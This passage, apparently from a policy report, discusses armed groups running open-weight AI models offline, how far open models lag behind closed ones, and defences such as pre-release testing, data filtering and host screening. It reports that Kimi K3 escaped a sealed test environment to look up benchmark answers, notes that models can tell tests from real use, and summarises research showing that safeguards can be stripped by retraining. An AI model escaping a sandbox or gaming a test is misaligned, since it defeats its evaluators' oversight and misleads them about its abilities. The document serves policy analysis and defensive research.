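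Phones can run smaller models. A model with 4 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 2 GB, which fits on a phone with 8 GB of memory. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. That model does one narrow job, and a general chatbot of similar size would make more mistakes than a larger one on a laptop.

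Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so by the same formula its weights take up 5,600 GB at 16 bits and 1,400 GB at 4 bits. Holding the 4-bit version would take the memory of 88 laptops with 16 GB each. The Chinese technology news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the same two sizes and concludes that a single computer with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running the model.

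The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but it may use a different set for the next one. A laptop with a big enough drive could try to read them from the drive as needed. At 4 bits per parameter, that means reading about 52 GB for every token. A drive that reads 5 GB a second would take about ten seconds per token and over an hour for a 400-token answer.

### How far behind is an open-weight model?

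The largest open-weight models are only a few months behind the best commercial ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

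Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, put the average lag at four months for the period since January 2026. Its estimate for hacking is longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier, though some of the scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

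None of these models fits on an ordinary laptop, so the figures describe what an armed group could get from a host. In August 2025 Epoch AI made a comparison more relevant to offline use, finding that a model running on one gaming graphics card, costing up to $2,500, could match the best models of six to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models for particular tests.

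The table compares some models from that period on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, using Epoch AI's data. The memory figures come from the formula above.

| Model | Released | Memory at 4 bits | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 4 GB | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 4.1 GB | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20B | August 2025 | 11 GB | 62% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | July 2025 | 15.5 GB | 71% |
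| GPT-4o, through OpenAI | May 2024 | Not published | 49% |
| GPT-5, through OpenAI | August 2025 | Not published | 85% |

Each question in the test has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent. In July 2024 an 8-billion-parameter model scored barely above that. Ten months later, a model of almost the same size scored 61 per cent, well above GPT-4o, one of the strongest commercial models of mid-2024. On this test at least, a model running offline on an ordinary laptop can now match the kind of commercial chatbot that Boko Haram's operators used in 2023 and early 2024. Small models have probably improved since August 2025.

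Test scores overstate the usefulness of small models in some ways. Small models can store fewer facts, and they cannot look anything up without an internet connection. They also tend to be weaker in languages such as Hausa. Wrong answers are more dangerous in bomb-making than in vehicle repair, because a bomb-maker who trusts one may be killed, while a mechanic fixing a clutch loses an afternoon.

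An armed group with internet access might therefore still prefer a commercial chatbot, which is better and needs no installation. As far as the interviews show, losing an account was only a nuisance. A local model would be more attractive for questions that commercial chatbots refuse, or where going online might reveal the group's position to an army.

### Who is known to run models locally?

The little that is known about local use often comes from people who also used a commercial model. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement who worked on a campaign to silence critics of the government at home and abroad, which the user called "cyber special operations". ChatGPT refused the user's request to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister.

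The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They also suggested that the wider campaign had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that it ran AI models locally, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in the reports, but it could not inspect the local models. If the user had also edited the reports with a local model, OpenAI might never have learned of the reports.

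Anthropic learned about local models in much the same way, from the Russian freelancers' drone software and the surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The Malian platform is a clear case of a government that is party to an armed conflict arranging to use AI where no provider can observe it.

Criminal hackers have left a different kind of evidence, because their victims can study the attacks. The NCSC mentioned cheap open models in its warning about AI-assisted attacks. The software used with these models is just as easy to get. Anthropic points to PentAGI, a free program that organises AI agents into a hacking operation, and says such programs reproduce much of what a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025.

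There is less evidence about jihadist groups. The privacy-focused tools that an Islamic State affiliate recommended could include models run on readers' own computers, but they could equally be websites that promise not to keep chats. The hosts of those websites would still receive the questions. The advice shows that supporters worry about providers' records, but not that anyone in a camp followed it.

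Former Boko Haram members named six commercial chatbots and, in the press accounts, described no model running offline. This is reasonable evidence that local models were not important to the group in 2023 and 2024, when models small enough to run on a laptop performed poorly, but it is weak evidence about 2026. If an ISWAP unit has since moved some of its work to a model on a laptop, the providers would have seen only less activity on its accounts.

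## What can be done if the use of open-weight models cannot be watched?

If nobody can see what an armed group asks a model on its own laptop, the developer has its best chance to limit misuse before it publishes the weights. It can test the model for dangerous abilities, make its safeguards harder to remove, and leave hazardous material out of its training data. After publication, companies that host the model can still screen requests, and websites can stop distributing altered models.

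### Testing before release

Developers can test a closed model with its safeguards on, because that is how people will use it, but an open-weight model needs a harsher test because users can retrain it. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before release by retraining them for harmful purposes, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to guide.

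Governments test open-weight models too. British and American agencies examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, which the strongest comparison models did on an average of 20 tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The US standards agency NIST gives its estimate of K3's hacking ability a wide margin of error because the estimate rests on this one benchmark. Moonshot has since published K3's weights.

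Tests can also misjudge what a model can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August K3 escaped from a sealed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Bengio and colleagues worry more that tests may miss a dangerous ability, because some models can tell a test from real use. A provider that discovers such a mistake can withdraw a closed model or add a classifier, but a developer cannot recall open weights that people have downloaded.

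An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, separates the question of whether a model contains dangerous information from whether it will provide that information to someone with terrorist intent. The second question matters much less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a user who can remove the refusals is limited only by the information the model contains.

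### Safeguards that resist removal

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the safeguards from all 21 open-weight models they tested in *TamperBench*, including five that other researchers had hardened. The altered models kept most of their general ability. Designers of hardened models often report that their defences survive thousands of retraining steps (each a small adjustment of the weights), but *TamperBench* notes that the best have lasted only several hundred in other teams' tests.

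These defences probably fail because developers add them after the model has learned the dangerous material. The extra training teaches the model not to use this material, but much of it seems to remain in the weights. This is the main reason for trying to stop the model from learning it at all.

### Leaving out the dangerous material

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AISI. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Their software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology. This flagged about 8 per cent of the main training collection. In the strictest version, they discarded all flagged documents. In another, they kept flagged documents for the last stage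 of training if a classifier rated them harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then asked the models about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall.

Next, the researchers tried to teach the models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text also quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge. Someone retraining a model only to improve its Hausa could therefore accidentally remove an added safeguard, but could not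 undo the filtering this way.

Even so, 305 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable documents. An ISWAP unit could probably raise that money more easily than it could find a biologist. The documents are also harder to get than the money. O'Brien and colleagues used a research collection that, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they chose not to publish the material their filter removed.

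In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) later tested a more precise filter, which removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one 30th of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger.

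In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words.

| Experiment | What the researchers left out | Largest model | Retraining |
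|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Virus proteins | 3 billion | $47–79 of computing restored the ability |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens restored it |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens restored it |

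The rows are not directly comparable because each team defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, which is easier than answering expert questions. Their suppression made the model about 20 times harder to retrain, but retraining it still took only 2.09 million tokens, or about 1.6 million words, the length of 16 novels.

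Filtering also depends on recognising which documents to remove, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies good labelling at scale as the method's weak point. Developers could instead confine the dangerous knowledge to one part of the network during training and remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this could give a developer two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

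### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and also trained a version that kept it. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for the version that kept the material and 33.3 per cent for the earlier K3.

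The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, and K3.1 Pro programs very well. Constantin reports that it scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot wants programmers to use the model, so it could hardly leave programming out.

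The CTC Sentinel article makes the same argument about chemistry. A model that can reason like a PhD chemist will understand explosives, because both abilities come from the same competence.

### Rare facts and ordinary advice

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost any part of the data.

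Much of the information that former Boko Haram members described asking for is widely available. To stop a model from helping with a slipping clutch, a developer would have to remove owners' manuals, mechanics' forums and a good deal of general writing about machines from its training data. The advice to send 20 men rather than 200 could come from almost any book on military history. A model trained without this material would be useless to the mechanic in Maiduguri, and it might still work out some of the answers from the remaining data.

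Explosives are an intermediate case. Some details are specialised enough to filter, but books on chemistry, mining and demolition cover much of the background. None of these experiments tested removing knowledge about explosives, so it is uncertain how far filtering would have hindered the bomb-makers.

A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no model withstood the combination of retraining and supplied text. The researchers argue that anyone who has the text could read it themselves, which is less reassuring if the reader is a fighter who needs a technical manual translated or explained.

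### After the weights are public

Hosts can still screen requests to the largest open-weight models, which few people can run themselves. But the same weights can behave differently on different hosts. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, got considerably different results when it tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on, and through an outside host without that filter. The model also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the outside host, so the missing filter may not explain the whole difference.

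If a country legally required every host to screen requests, careful hosts would not lose customers to careless ones, but an armed group could still use a host in another country. Bengio and colleagues also list as an open question who should be legally responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The candidates include the developer, the person who altered the model, the website that distributed it and the host that ran it.

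Repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub can forbid models altered for harmful purposes and take them down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but motivated people can find copies elsewhere. These measures might have little effect on ISWAP, whose foreign trainers could bring a model with them just as they brought laptops. Repositories would also have to judge why someone altered a model, since researchers remove safeguards to study them.

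Controlling access to datasets may be at least as useful. If the main obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge is finding suitable documents, a repository that publishes them makes the developer's filtering easier to undo. Researchers must apply on Hugging Face for access to the biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used, and a repository could require the same for other hazardous collections.

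Developers could also use captured laptops and interviews with former fighters to decide what to test next. If a group's laptops contained hundreds of questions about vehicles and failed attacks and none about viruses, a developer would know that its biology tests, however worthwhile, did not cover what the group wanted.

Governments can also control the materials that an attack requires. Bengio and colleagues describe checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and a supplier can carry these out without knowing whether the customer used an AI model. The same is true of checks on people who buy detonators. There is little evidence yet of how well such measures limit harm from AI, and they offer no protection when an armed group uses a model's advice to plan a better ambush.

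### The argument over open release

Critics of open release argue that it lets people easily escape the controls on closed models. AISI warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. Boko Haram's operators already switched to another company's chatbot when one refused, and a model without safeguards would give them an option that no provider could take away. CFG, a European think tank, warns that one major misuse could turn the public against openness. It wants clear standards for which models developers may release.

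Researchers have found that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that these models are increasingly capable, but they have not measured how often armed groups turn to them after a provider refuses their requests or bans them.

Supporters of open-weight models point to people whom closed models serve badly. Bengio and colleagues write that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk being excluded from the benefits of AI. Local developers can adapt an open-weight model to a language that large companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own devices. In a foreword to their review, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls "responsible openness" of AI models essential for India and the Global South.

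These benefits matter in conflict zones too. A clinic in Sudan can't officially use Claude and may have no connection on many days, but an open-weight model on a laptop would still work. A journalist in Mali could use one to summarise her notes without sending them over a network that the intelligence service watches. There seem to be no figures on how many people in war zones use open-weight models this way, and private use is hard to count.

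Much of the dispute is about what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. Moonshot used similar reasoning when it said that the cuts to K3.1 Pro were meant to avoid pushing the limits of freely available models. DeepSeek reported that its open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same hacking test, so a model that scored 81 per cent did not raise the highest score among open models.

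The weakness of this approach is that small increases add up. If ten developers in turn each released a model that scored three points higher than the last, each could call its contribution minor, but together they would have raised the maximum score by 30 points.

The marginal risk of an open-weight model also depends on how well providers control their closed models. Former Boko Haram members considered refusals manageable, so an open-weight model might have added little to what they could already get in 2024. If providers became much better at finding and banning such users, the same model would add more.

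Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark comes closest to measuring what models add to web search. About a third of responses gave usable help beyond equivalent searches, but that figure combines open and closed models, and the benchmark did not test whether anyone could use the answers to carry out an attack. In a camp without internet access, a model on a laptop should instead be compared with the books and experienced people available there. It could add much more in that setting, both for a bomb-maker and for a nurse.
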